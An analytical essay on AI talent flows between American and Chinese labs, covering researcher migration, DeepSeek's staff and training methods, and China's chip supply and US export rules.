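More recently, the Trump administration has begun to revoke the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government, KrASIA reported. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions, according to The Economist. The Economist also reported that some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel they have to explain that they aren't corporate spies. Many are wary of traveling abroad in case officials don't let them back in (Metz and Tan).

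Metz and Tan call Silicon Valley's fears of theft "not unfounded" and cite a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. But they do not connect the break-in to any employee, so it is poor evidence about the loyalty of Chinese staff. Sheehan argues in KrASIA that nobody can know how many people are spying, but that the losses from spying could hardly match what Chinese researchers contribute. This is a good argument for hiring them in general, but it doesn't help a security team decide which employees should have access to a model's weights.

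This suspicion would probably keep some Chinese-born staff quiet during a refusal. Trump has already called the push for an AI slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, and a Chinese-born engineer who declined to work on an American model would be an easier target for that charge than an American-born colleague who did the same. Employees who need clearance from a security team to do their jobs would also have good reason to avoid a public fight with their employer. So even if few Chinese-born staff joined a refusal, the rest might still object to the work.

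### Would staff born in China go to China?

A lab's dependence on Chinese-born researchers doesn't generally mean that they would take their work to China if they left. "Chinese-born" covers people who arrived last year as well as people who have been American citizens for decades. Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, co-founded the American company World Labs. Kaiming He did his best-known work at Microsoft's lab in Beijing and then built a career in the United States. Of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, only ten had moved to Chinese institutions after six years.

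Some researchers find China attractive. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told KrASIA that people could work at the frontier in China too. But a student choosing a first job has less to give up than an employee with a home, a family and unvested shares in California. An employee who leaves a lab may also be objecting to the employer rather than the country.

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua and Stanford, is a well-documented example. Yao joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and resigned on September 19, 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of the decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", in particular an announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". Yao thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description, but saw no way to stay.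 The other 60% mostly involved internal information Yao could not disclose. Yao also wanted to work at a second lab.

Yao started at Google DeepMind ten days after resigning and was still there in June 2026, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026). So a Chinese researcher who left an American lab partly because of its hostility to China went to another American-owned lab rather than to China. One case can't show how common this is, and Yao's undisclosed reasons for leaving may have mattered more.

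The move was also quick. A visa holder with a ten-day gap between jobs would be well within the current 60-day grace period, but could have trouble if the government abolished it. Contracts can also slow people down. Google DeepMind holds some researchers to noncompete clauses that keep them from joining rivals for six to 12 months, according to Fortune (2025). These clauses would delay a move to another Western lab as well as to a Chinese one, though enforcing them against a company in Beijing might be difficult.

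Another AI researcher called Yao Shunyu, whose name ends in a different Chinese character, did go to China. KrASIA reported that this Yao left OpenAI for Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. Anyone who confuses the two could wrongly believe that a researcher quit an American lab over its attitude to China and then joined a Chinese one, but neither is known to have done both.

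## Do researchers who leave Western labs go to China, and do Chinese labs need them?

Chinese-origin researchers who have settled in America rarely go back. Of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 to 2025, 87 stayed at American institutions, ten went to Chinese companies or universities and three went to other countries. Historically, about 90% of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate have stayed long term. Six years of visa trouble, prosecutions and pandemic travel bans therefore seem to have had little effect on whether this group stayed.

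With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who return over six years could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Of the ten who went back, five became professors, two founded startups and two took senior jobs at large technology companies. So only about four in 100 joined or founded a Chinese company that could take up a project refused at an American lab.

But ten of the 13 people who left American institutions went to China, so a researcher forced out by the visa rules may well go there too.

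In April 2026 the Financial Times counted more than 30 returns to China in twelve months, but this doesn't prove an exodus, because the old rate would produce at least that many. Carnegie China's 2025 sample includes about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, or about 3,100 when scaled up to all of that year's NeurIPS authors. If 10% of them returned over six years, about 50 would return each year. The count can't rule out a rise either, because a newspaper will miss most people who aren't prominent, and the real number of returns is probably well above 30.

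Returns have clearly risen among people who have just finished their studies. *The Great AI Return* (2026), a blog post, cites a finding by The Economist that only 12% of Chinese AI researchers with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China in 2019, and that the share had grown by 2025. We can roughly estimate the 2025 share from the talent studies. That year, about 68% of Chinese-origin researchers worked in China, and about 60% had gone to graduate school there. If 90% of those who studied in China stayed, they make up 54 of the 68 percentage points, and the other 14 are mostly people who came back from abroad. Since about 40% of all Chinese-origin researchers had gone to graduate school outside China, this means about 35% of that group returned. If 95% of those who studied in China stayed, the share who returned is about 28%. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas gave KrASIA a similar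 guess, that 30% of the AI researchers around the student return.

New graduates don't yet work at a lab, so they can't take part in a refusal. When they leave the United States, American labs lose future staff, whether or not any researchers refuse work.

### Why they go

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, is the best-known returnee. He studied at Tsinghua University and took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he co-wrote Transformer-XL, an influential paper on language models. According to Wu (2026), a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, Yang turned down an Apple executive's offer of a job in the company's Beijing office, as well as research posts he could have had at Stanford or MIT. His doctoral supervisor, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, said that Yang had several ways to stay in America but would regret it all his life if he didn't at least try to start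 a company.

Sheehan and Zhuang date Yang's return to 2023, the year he founded Moonshot, while Wu says he decided to go home when he finished his doctorate in 2019. On Wu's account, Yang left as a new graduate who had interned at Google and Meta, not as an established employee of an American lab.

Other Chinese founders with similar backgrounds told Wu that starting a company was easier in China, where they had more contacts, felt more comfortable with the culture and had more engineers to hire from. One said his startup would have been worth at least ten times as much in America, but he preferred China because he thought he had a much better chance there of building applications such as self-driving that outperforms humans. These founders accept disadvantages, including a shortage of advanced chips, the risk of political interference and less venture capital.

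Big Chinese companies have also hired senior people directly from American labs. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, in early 2025 to lead basic AI research. He and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who joined Tencent, each got authority over a research program, which few researchers at an American lab can expect.

Pay in China has improved too. *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes headhunters in Beijing approaching Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI. They promise Silicon Valley pay without the headaches of working there. Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them, according to Stan. A Chinese salary is no longer an obvious sacrifice, though an employee with a large stake in OpenAI or Anthropic might still lose a great deal of money by leaving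 early.

University researchers more often mention obstacles in the West. Dozens of scientists and other experts left the United States and Britain for China in the first half of 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026). They complained of too little funding and too few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects. One of them, the chip scientist Jiang Jianfeng, was supervising doctoral students at Peking University within 18 months, while most academics need eight to ten years after a doctorate to do so. Fear is also a factor. Wu cites a Stanford survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States, in which 73% said they felt unsafe as academic researchers.

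None of these researchers is reported to have left because they objected to the work itself. People might not mention such an objection to a new employer or a reporter, but it would be a strange reason to join Moonshot or ByteDance, which are trying to build the same kind of system. The closest case is the other Yao Shunyu, the physicist who left Anthropic partly over its statements about China and then went to Google DeepMind.

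Most of the researchers who have returned to China so far wanted to do more AI research, with more freedom or a better title. Their record is therefore a better guide to what researchers would do if a colleague's refusal ended their project than to what the colleague who refused would do.

### What slows a move

Google DeepMind's noncompete clauses, which can last a year, matter mostly in London. English courts enforce noncompetes they find reasonable, but California voids almost all of them. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco could therefore start at a rival the day after quitting.

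A year-long noncompete also protects some of the West's lead even if the researcher then moves to China, because what they know loses value while they wait. If Chinese models are six months behind, then by the time the clause expires, a Chinese lab may already have worked out much of what a DeepMind researcher in London knew when they left.

China's own travel rules are a bigger deterrent. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). By May 2026, government agencies were requiring some people in advanced AI work, including staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). *China restricts travel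 for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that the rule covers founders and researchers as well as executives, but that outsiders don't know how senior someone must be for it to apply.

The Chinese government had already told Meta in April to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and it had stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

The limits tightened again in September, when new rules allowed exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips abroad. InternetUA's summary of that report (2026) adds that officials plan to add more people to the list.

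These rules help Chinese labs keep the people they have but make it harder to attract people who have settled elsewhere. A researcher with a house in California and children at school there would have to consider that a visit to Beijing might become an indefinite stay. Damien Ma of Carnegie China told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, as Nusca reports. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious people may now leave China early in their careers, before the rules apply to them. That would send some researchers toward Western labs.

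A researcher can also work for a Chinese company without going to China. ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle, and KrASIA reported that ByteDance's recruiters at NeurIPS in San Diego spoke both English and Chinese. Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou also had stands there and hoped to recruit returnees. A study that sorts people by where they live would count an engineer who joined ByteDance in Seattle as working in America. The follow-up of 100 researchers sorted people by institution, so it should have caught such a move if the person's profile named the right employer.

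Researchers with no Chinese background almost never go to China, although The Straits Times reports that the country has made recruiting the world's best scientists a national priority. One prominent exception is Omar Yaghi, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who joined Tsinghua in 2026 to lead a research center that uses AI. He specializes in materials, so his move is weak evidence of whether an American who trains frontier models would go.

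### An illustration with 350 refusers

The numbers in this example are invented, except those taken from the talent studies. Suppose that 10% of the roughly 3,500 top-tier researchers whom Carnegie China traced in the United States refuse some kind of work and leave their jobs, and that 42% of these 350 people are of Chinese origin. That is higher than their share of the whole group, about 36%, so the example favors the objection.

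This gives 147 Chinese-origin refusers. If a tenth of them go to China, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, about 15 people would join the about 4,200 top-tier researchers already there in the same sample, an increase of less than half a percent. If all 147 went, the increase would be 3.5%.

A tenth may be too low, because the ten returnees in the follow-up left over six years and most of their colleagues had no reason to look for a new job. Suppose instead that a third of the 147 lose their right to stay in America, and that ten in 13 of them choose China, as did those who left in the follow-up. Then about 38 would go, which adds 0.9%, though some of them would become professors.

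| Assumption about the 147 | People who go to China | Increase in China's top tier |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth go | 15 | 0.4% |
| A third must leave the US, and 10 in 13 of them choose China | 38 | 0.9% |
| All go | 147 | 3.5% |

In each case, American employers lose 350 people from the refused work, or 10% of the group.

### How a few people can count for more

Counting Yang Zhilin as one researcher may understate his influence. In July 2026, about three years after he founded Moonshot, it released Kimi K3, which commentators ranked with the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wu, Moonshot's team had 300 people. If Yang had taken the job at Apple, those engineers would probably have found work at other Chinese companies, but Moonshot as it exists might never have been founded.

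Scientists who return to China tend to be unusually capable. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from SCCEI, a Stanford center that studies China's economy, tracks returnees in all fields. The number returning each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the nearly 10,000 who returned in that period came from the United States. Over roughly the same years, top-performing Chinese scientists in America became about three percentage points more likely to return than weaker ones. Returnees also improved the work of their local collaborators.

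The pattern continued in 2026, when more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for top jobs in China, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). But that article and the Stanford brief mostly concern academic science, where a returning professor may bring a line of research that the university lacked. An engineer who joins ByteDance should make less of a difference, because thousands of colleagues there are already training large models.

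When a researcher moves to China, America's loss and China's gain may also be unequal. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that the harm to the United States when a celebrated scientist returns to China is less clear-cut than most observers assume. A researcher who has refused to work on an American project, for example, has already stopped contributing to it, so moving to China does that project no further harm but could still help the Chinese one.

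So the 15 people in the example could matter a great deal if two of them had led a frontier training run, but hardly at all if they were ordinary members of large teams. Conference papers don't show which kind of person would go. The known returnees include several leaders, partly because reporters write about leaders and partly because Chinese companies offer leaders their best terms.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

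DeepSeek provides the best evidence on whether a Chinese lab needs people from Western ones, because it names its staff on its papers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the 223 people credited on its first five papers. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free catalog of academic publications, and used a script to reconstruct where that person had worked or studied.

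Of the 201 people whose institutional records were found, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point. Thirty-one of the 49 had an American affiliation for just one year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five years or more.

The Hoover Institution's 2026 update adds the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, down from 55.2% a year earlier. If the other 85 had all done the same, the share of the full group would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The higher end seems more likely, because the ten people without records in the first study had published very little and were probably junior staff.

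Both studies also identify a core group of 31 people credited on every paper. These should be the same 31 people, since anyone credited on all seven papers must have been credited on the first five. In the first study, nearly all of them worked in research and engineering. DeepSeek apparently kept this group together for more than a year after its R1 model made it famous, or at least kept crediting people who had left.

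According to the update, ten of the 31 had careers wholly in China. A year earlier, Zegart and Johnston put the number at 14 of the 28 for whom they had data. The same people's pasts can hardly have changed that much in a year, so the difference probably comes from changes in the catalog's records.

The catalog may also have merged the records of different people, since many people in China share a name. Among the American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors, Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer center in Houston and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. They place Dejian Yang, a core contributor to R1, at the British branch of Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies. Some AI researchers do have a background in medicine, but so many medical employers suggest that the catalog has confused some of DeepSeek's staff with namesakes.

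Such mistakes would mostly make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. If the catalog merges the records of an engineer who never left Hangzhou with those of a chemist in New Jersey, it will wrongly show that the engineer worked in the United States. The true share of staff who have spent their whole careers in China is therefore probably above 53.5%.

The same problem affects the finding that people with American ties are the most accomplished. The 80 such people in the update average 4,108 citations by other papers. In the first study, those with American ties averaged about 2,200, compared with about 1,060 for all the authors. But a merged profile combines two people's citations as well as their countries, so errors would produce this pattern even if there were no real difference. People who have worked abroad also tend to be older and have had more time to collect citations.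 Some of the difference may be real, but citations don't measure how much any of these people contributed to DeepSeek's models.

The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This can't be a general rate of return, because the sample covers only people named on DeepSeek papers. It leaves out most of those who didn't return, such as Chinese engineers who stayed at Google for life. Wu's column is therefore wrong to treat the figure as the share of people with American training who eventually went home. A share of only 70% is surprising, since everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's models. Former interns, people who have since left and mistaken identities could explain the other 30%.

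Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a short version of the first study, recommends that American policymakers compete harder for such people. That advice makes sense as a way to keep American labs strong, but following it would not have stopped DeepSeek from finding staff, because more than half of the people DeepSeek credits had never attended an American university or worked for an American employer.

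Chinese labs as a group may rely more on leaders with foreign experience than DeepSeek's staff list suggests. Moonshot's founder trained in America, and ByteDance and Tencent have put people from American labs in charge of research.

### Know-how that travels only with people

Most of DeepSeek's researchers trained in China, but the lab may still have needed the others. About 30% of the authors with known affiliations had some American tie, and a lab may depend heavily on a few of its people. The strongest evidence that Chinese teams can manage alone is DeepSeek's training of V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version because something had gone wrong. Steady runs of that size take practical skill as well as theory, and most of the people who did the work had learned it in China.

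Outsiders can learn a good deal about methods from papers and released models, but a researcher who has worked on a frontier model also knows which promising ideas failed, which data turned out to be worth paying for and how to spot early signs of trouble. Labs seldom publish their failures, and a finished model doesn't reveal them.

Suppose a lab has five plausible ways to fix a problem, only one of which works, and testing each takes a month. If it tries them in random order, it will find the right one in the third month on average. A new colleague who already knows which one works saves the lab two months. The saving is greater for a lab with few chips if each test uses a large share of them.

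If a Chinese lab would have found a method on its own in six months, hiring someone who knows it can save at most six months on that method. American labs also know things they haven't yet put into a product, so the most a hire could save may be somewhat longer than the gap between released models suggests. The knowledge goes out of date too, so someone who left OpenAI two years ago has fewer secrets to offer than someone who left last week.

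Chinese labs can do general capability research without recruiting the Western researchers who refuse to do it. They already have thousands of qualified people and several teams that have trained models close to the frontier. A few well-chosen recruits could still save them months on particular problems.

For a narrower project, much depends on when researchers refuse. If they refuse before the project starts, nobody has any experience of it to take to China. If they refuse halfway through, a small group will know what the lab tried and how far it got. They would be the most useful recruits for a Chinese lab, and the easiest to hire would be the colleagues who had wanted to finish the project.

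## Do Chinese labs have the computing power to take on more work?

Chinese labs have thousands of qualified researchers, but they have fewer and weaker chips than American labs, largely because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. DeepSeek has still trained models close to the frontier by using each chip more efficiently. Whether Chinese labs could take on more work depends on how much efficiency can make up for the shortage, how many chips the labs can get and what they already use those chips for.

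### How DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips

DeepSeek released V3, the model R1 is built on, in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, for China to comply with the export rules of the time.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all of the model's parameters, or weights. V3 is a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token. Most of its layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. A shared part also processes every token. V3 therefore needs about as much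 computation per token as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, but it can store much more information.

This saves little if the router keeps sending work to the same experts, because the chips that hold them fall behind while others sit idle. Earlier models used a penalty during training to discourage this, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that affects whether the router chooses it but not how much its output counts. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

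The experts are on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to each other. V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and arranged the work so that chips could process one batch of text while sending another.

The next improvement reduced memory use. To choose the next token, a model uses attention to draw information from earlier ones. For each earlier token it stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation this store, the KV cache, can fill a chip's memory and limit how many users the chip can serve. V3 multiplies its internal description of each token, *h*, by a matrix *W* to get a much shorter list of numbers, *c* = *Wh*. It stores *c* and a few extra numbers that record the token's position, and other matrices expand *c* into keys and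 values when needed. As an invented example, suppose each layer has 100 attention heads, and each head uses 100 numbers for its key and 100 for its value. An ordinary cache would hold 20,000 numbers per token in each layer. If *c* had 500 numbers, the cache would be about 40 times smaller.

DeepSeek also used less precise arithmetic. Labs usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of the multiplication for V3 in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so scaling a set of numbers to fit one unusually large value can round the small ones to zero. DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers their own scales, added up intermediate results more precisely and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In tests on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

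### How R1 learned from groups of answers

R1 owes its reasoning ability mostly to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program checks each final answer against the correct one or runs the code the model has written. Each answer gets a reward *r*, which the training software converts into a score by comparing it with the rest of the group:

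score = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

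PPO, the usual method before this, trains a second model to predict how good an answer will be and compares the actual reward with that prediction. Replacing the prediction with the group's average removes the need for a second large model, which saves memory and compute. A checking program also costs much less than paying people to grade answers or write out reasoning for the model to copy.

DeepSeek first applied the method to V3 without giving it worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

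### What $5.576 million paid for

V3's final training run used 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, running for an hour. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million of these hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the later stages that made it a useful assistant took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

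That figure is what it would cost someone who already knew the method to repeat the final training run. DeepSeek's report excludes the cost of earlier research and trial runs, and the figure also leaves out salaries and what the company paid for its own chips. A Chinese lab that took up an unfamiliar project would have to pay these costs too.

The standard estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. Two are for passing a token through the model, and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

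6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. Some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but we can use this estimate for a rough check. Spread over the pre-training hours, it comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 17% of the chip's theoretical maximum in 8-bit arithmetic. That is a believable rate for a model that has to move so much data over slow connections. We can't tell from this check how many other runs DeepSeek paid for.

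*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse despite being trained on better chips for 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3. But Llama used all of its parameters for every token, while V3, a mixture-of-experts model, used only some. The comparison therefore exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage over labs that had already adopted mixtures of experts without publishing the details.

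The same kind of estimate shows that building on a finished model can take little computing power. Even if every R1-Zero answer had been as long as the settings allowed, generating the answers and training on them would have taken about 2% as much arithmetic as pre-training V3. The share of chip time was probably larger, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text. Still, a lab that already had a strong model could run a narrow project of this kind on a small part of its chips.

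### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its current generation of models in April 2026. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion (3%) of them per token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the six-operations rule, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's, so DeepSeek used some of the compute it had saved for a larger training run.

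V4's main improvement is in handling long texts, which matter for AI agents that have to keep track of many steps. V3 shrank the stored description of each token. V4 also merges the descriptions of neighboring tokens, then either uses only the merged entries that seem most relevant or merges so heavily that it can use all of them. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the stored descriptions. V4 also stores its experts' weights in just 4 bits each. In September DeepSeek followed with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a smaller model designed to make agents cheaper to run.

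Other Chinese companies have trained similar models. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), Cunningham estimates the compute used to train two of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and LongCat 2.0 from the delivery company Meituan. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained K3 on, so Cunningham assumes the same amount as for LongCat.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
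|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Cunningham's own figure for K3 is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Either way, it is about seven times V3's compute.

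### Why cheaper methods don't close the gap

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them too. Suppose an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do. Each lab can now train a model that previously needed twice its chips. The Chinese lab reaches any given level of capability sooner than it otherwise would, but the American lab still has ten times as much effective computing power.

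According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could do a given training run roughly 20 months after the leader. Chinese models trail by much less than 20 months, so Chinese labs must also be catching up in other ways, including by learning from American models.

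Efficient methods narrow the gap when the leading labs already use them in secret. If a Chinese lab works out and publishes a method that OpenAI has used for a year, only the Chinese lab benefits. It can keep catching up this way until it knows what the leading labs know. Some of DeepSeek's methods also mainly address its own hardware limits. For example, scheduling work around slow connections between chips helps less when a lab's chips have fast ones.

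*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even the most effective hardware controls couldn't completely stop AI from improving in the countries they target, and V3 supports that conclusion. But a lab can keep improving its AI without having spare computing power for projects that others abandon.

### How many chips China makes

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The measure leaves out memory and software, where Chinese chips are also weaker.

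Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their total computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia would produce. The fastest Ascend chip now available does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

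The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Half of the 2026 chips use a slower memory that China can make in quantity, and Huawei designed those chips mainly for reading users' prompts. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if smugglers brought in ten times China's domestic supply of that memory in 2028, the share would rise to only about 11%.

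Cunningham lists several Chinese suppliers besides Huawei, including Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025. These chips use different software and connections, so a lab can't easily combine them with Huawei's for one large training run, but it can move smaller jobs onto them.

China's largest AI data centers are much smaller than those in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia reached about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the world's largest two years earlier, with about 80,000, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since doubled every seven months. At that rate, the largest site would have had more than ten times Horinger's capacity by August 2026. Horinger is growing more slowly, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 in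 early 2028.

But 81,000 H100-equivalents is plenty for a single training run. V3's pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, which Horinger could, on paper, repeat in about 33 hours. Ascend chips lose more of their theoretical speed in training than Nvidia's do, so the real time would be longer, but probably still days. A single site is also a poor guide to China's total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which surveyed more than 500 systems up to early 2025, found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

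China can get more chips if the US allows it. Since January 2026, the US has considered applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Some chips also get in despite the rules. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language news, cites a report that big Chinese companies are increasingly buying restricted Nvidia B300s directly instead of through intermediaries.

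### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese labs have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. In May, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) clarified that sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even outside China. But a Chinese lab could still use chips someone else owned, for example in a Malaysian data center.

BIS said a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 was meant to keep companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on chip shipments. Advanced American chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia,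 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Its effect will depend on how much compute officials count as significant, how many licenses they grant and whether they can find out who is renting which chips.

*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and favors overseas providers. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

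If doubling the time between releases halved progress, Moonshot would work at a fraction *p* = 0.5 of its old speed. In the earlier example, American labs led by six months and lost that lead when a refusal halved their progress for a year. If all Chinese labs slowed as much as Moonshot expects to, the lead would stay at 6 + (0.5 − 0.5) × 12 = 6 months. This probably overstates the slowdown, since Moonshot might put more improvements into each release, and labs with their own chips should slow down less.

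Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. In the meantime Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model a quarter of the size. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Labs that are short of chips can evidently keep releasing better models for a while by improving the ones they have.

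The Business Times reported that data centers in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. Some of the rented compute that Chinese labs lose may therefore go to their American rivals.

### What extra work would displace

AI labs use chips to train new models, run finished models for users and carry out experiments to decide what to train next. If a Chinese lab took up a project that Western researchers had refused, the project would compete with all three uses, but those uses don't all need the same kind of chip.

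Huawei's chips are weakest at final training runs. These need tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks, so one chip's failure can hold up all the others. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much training work as eight to ten Huawei Ascend chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. Huawei's chips also delayed the training of an earlier DeepSeek model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

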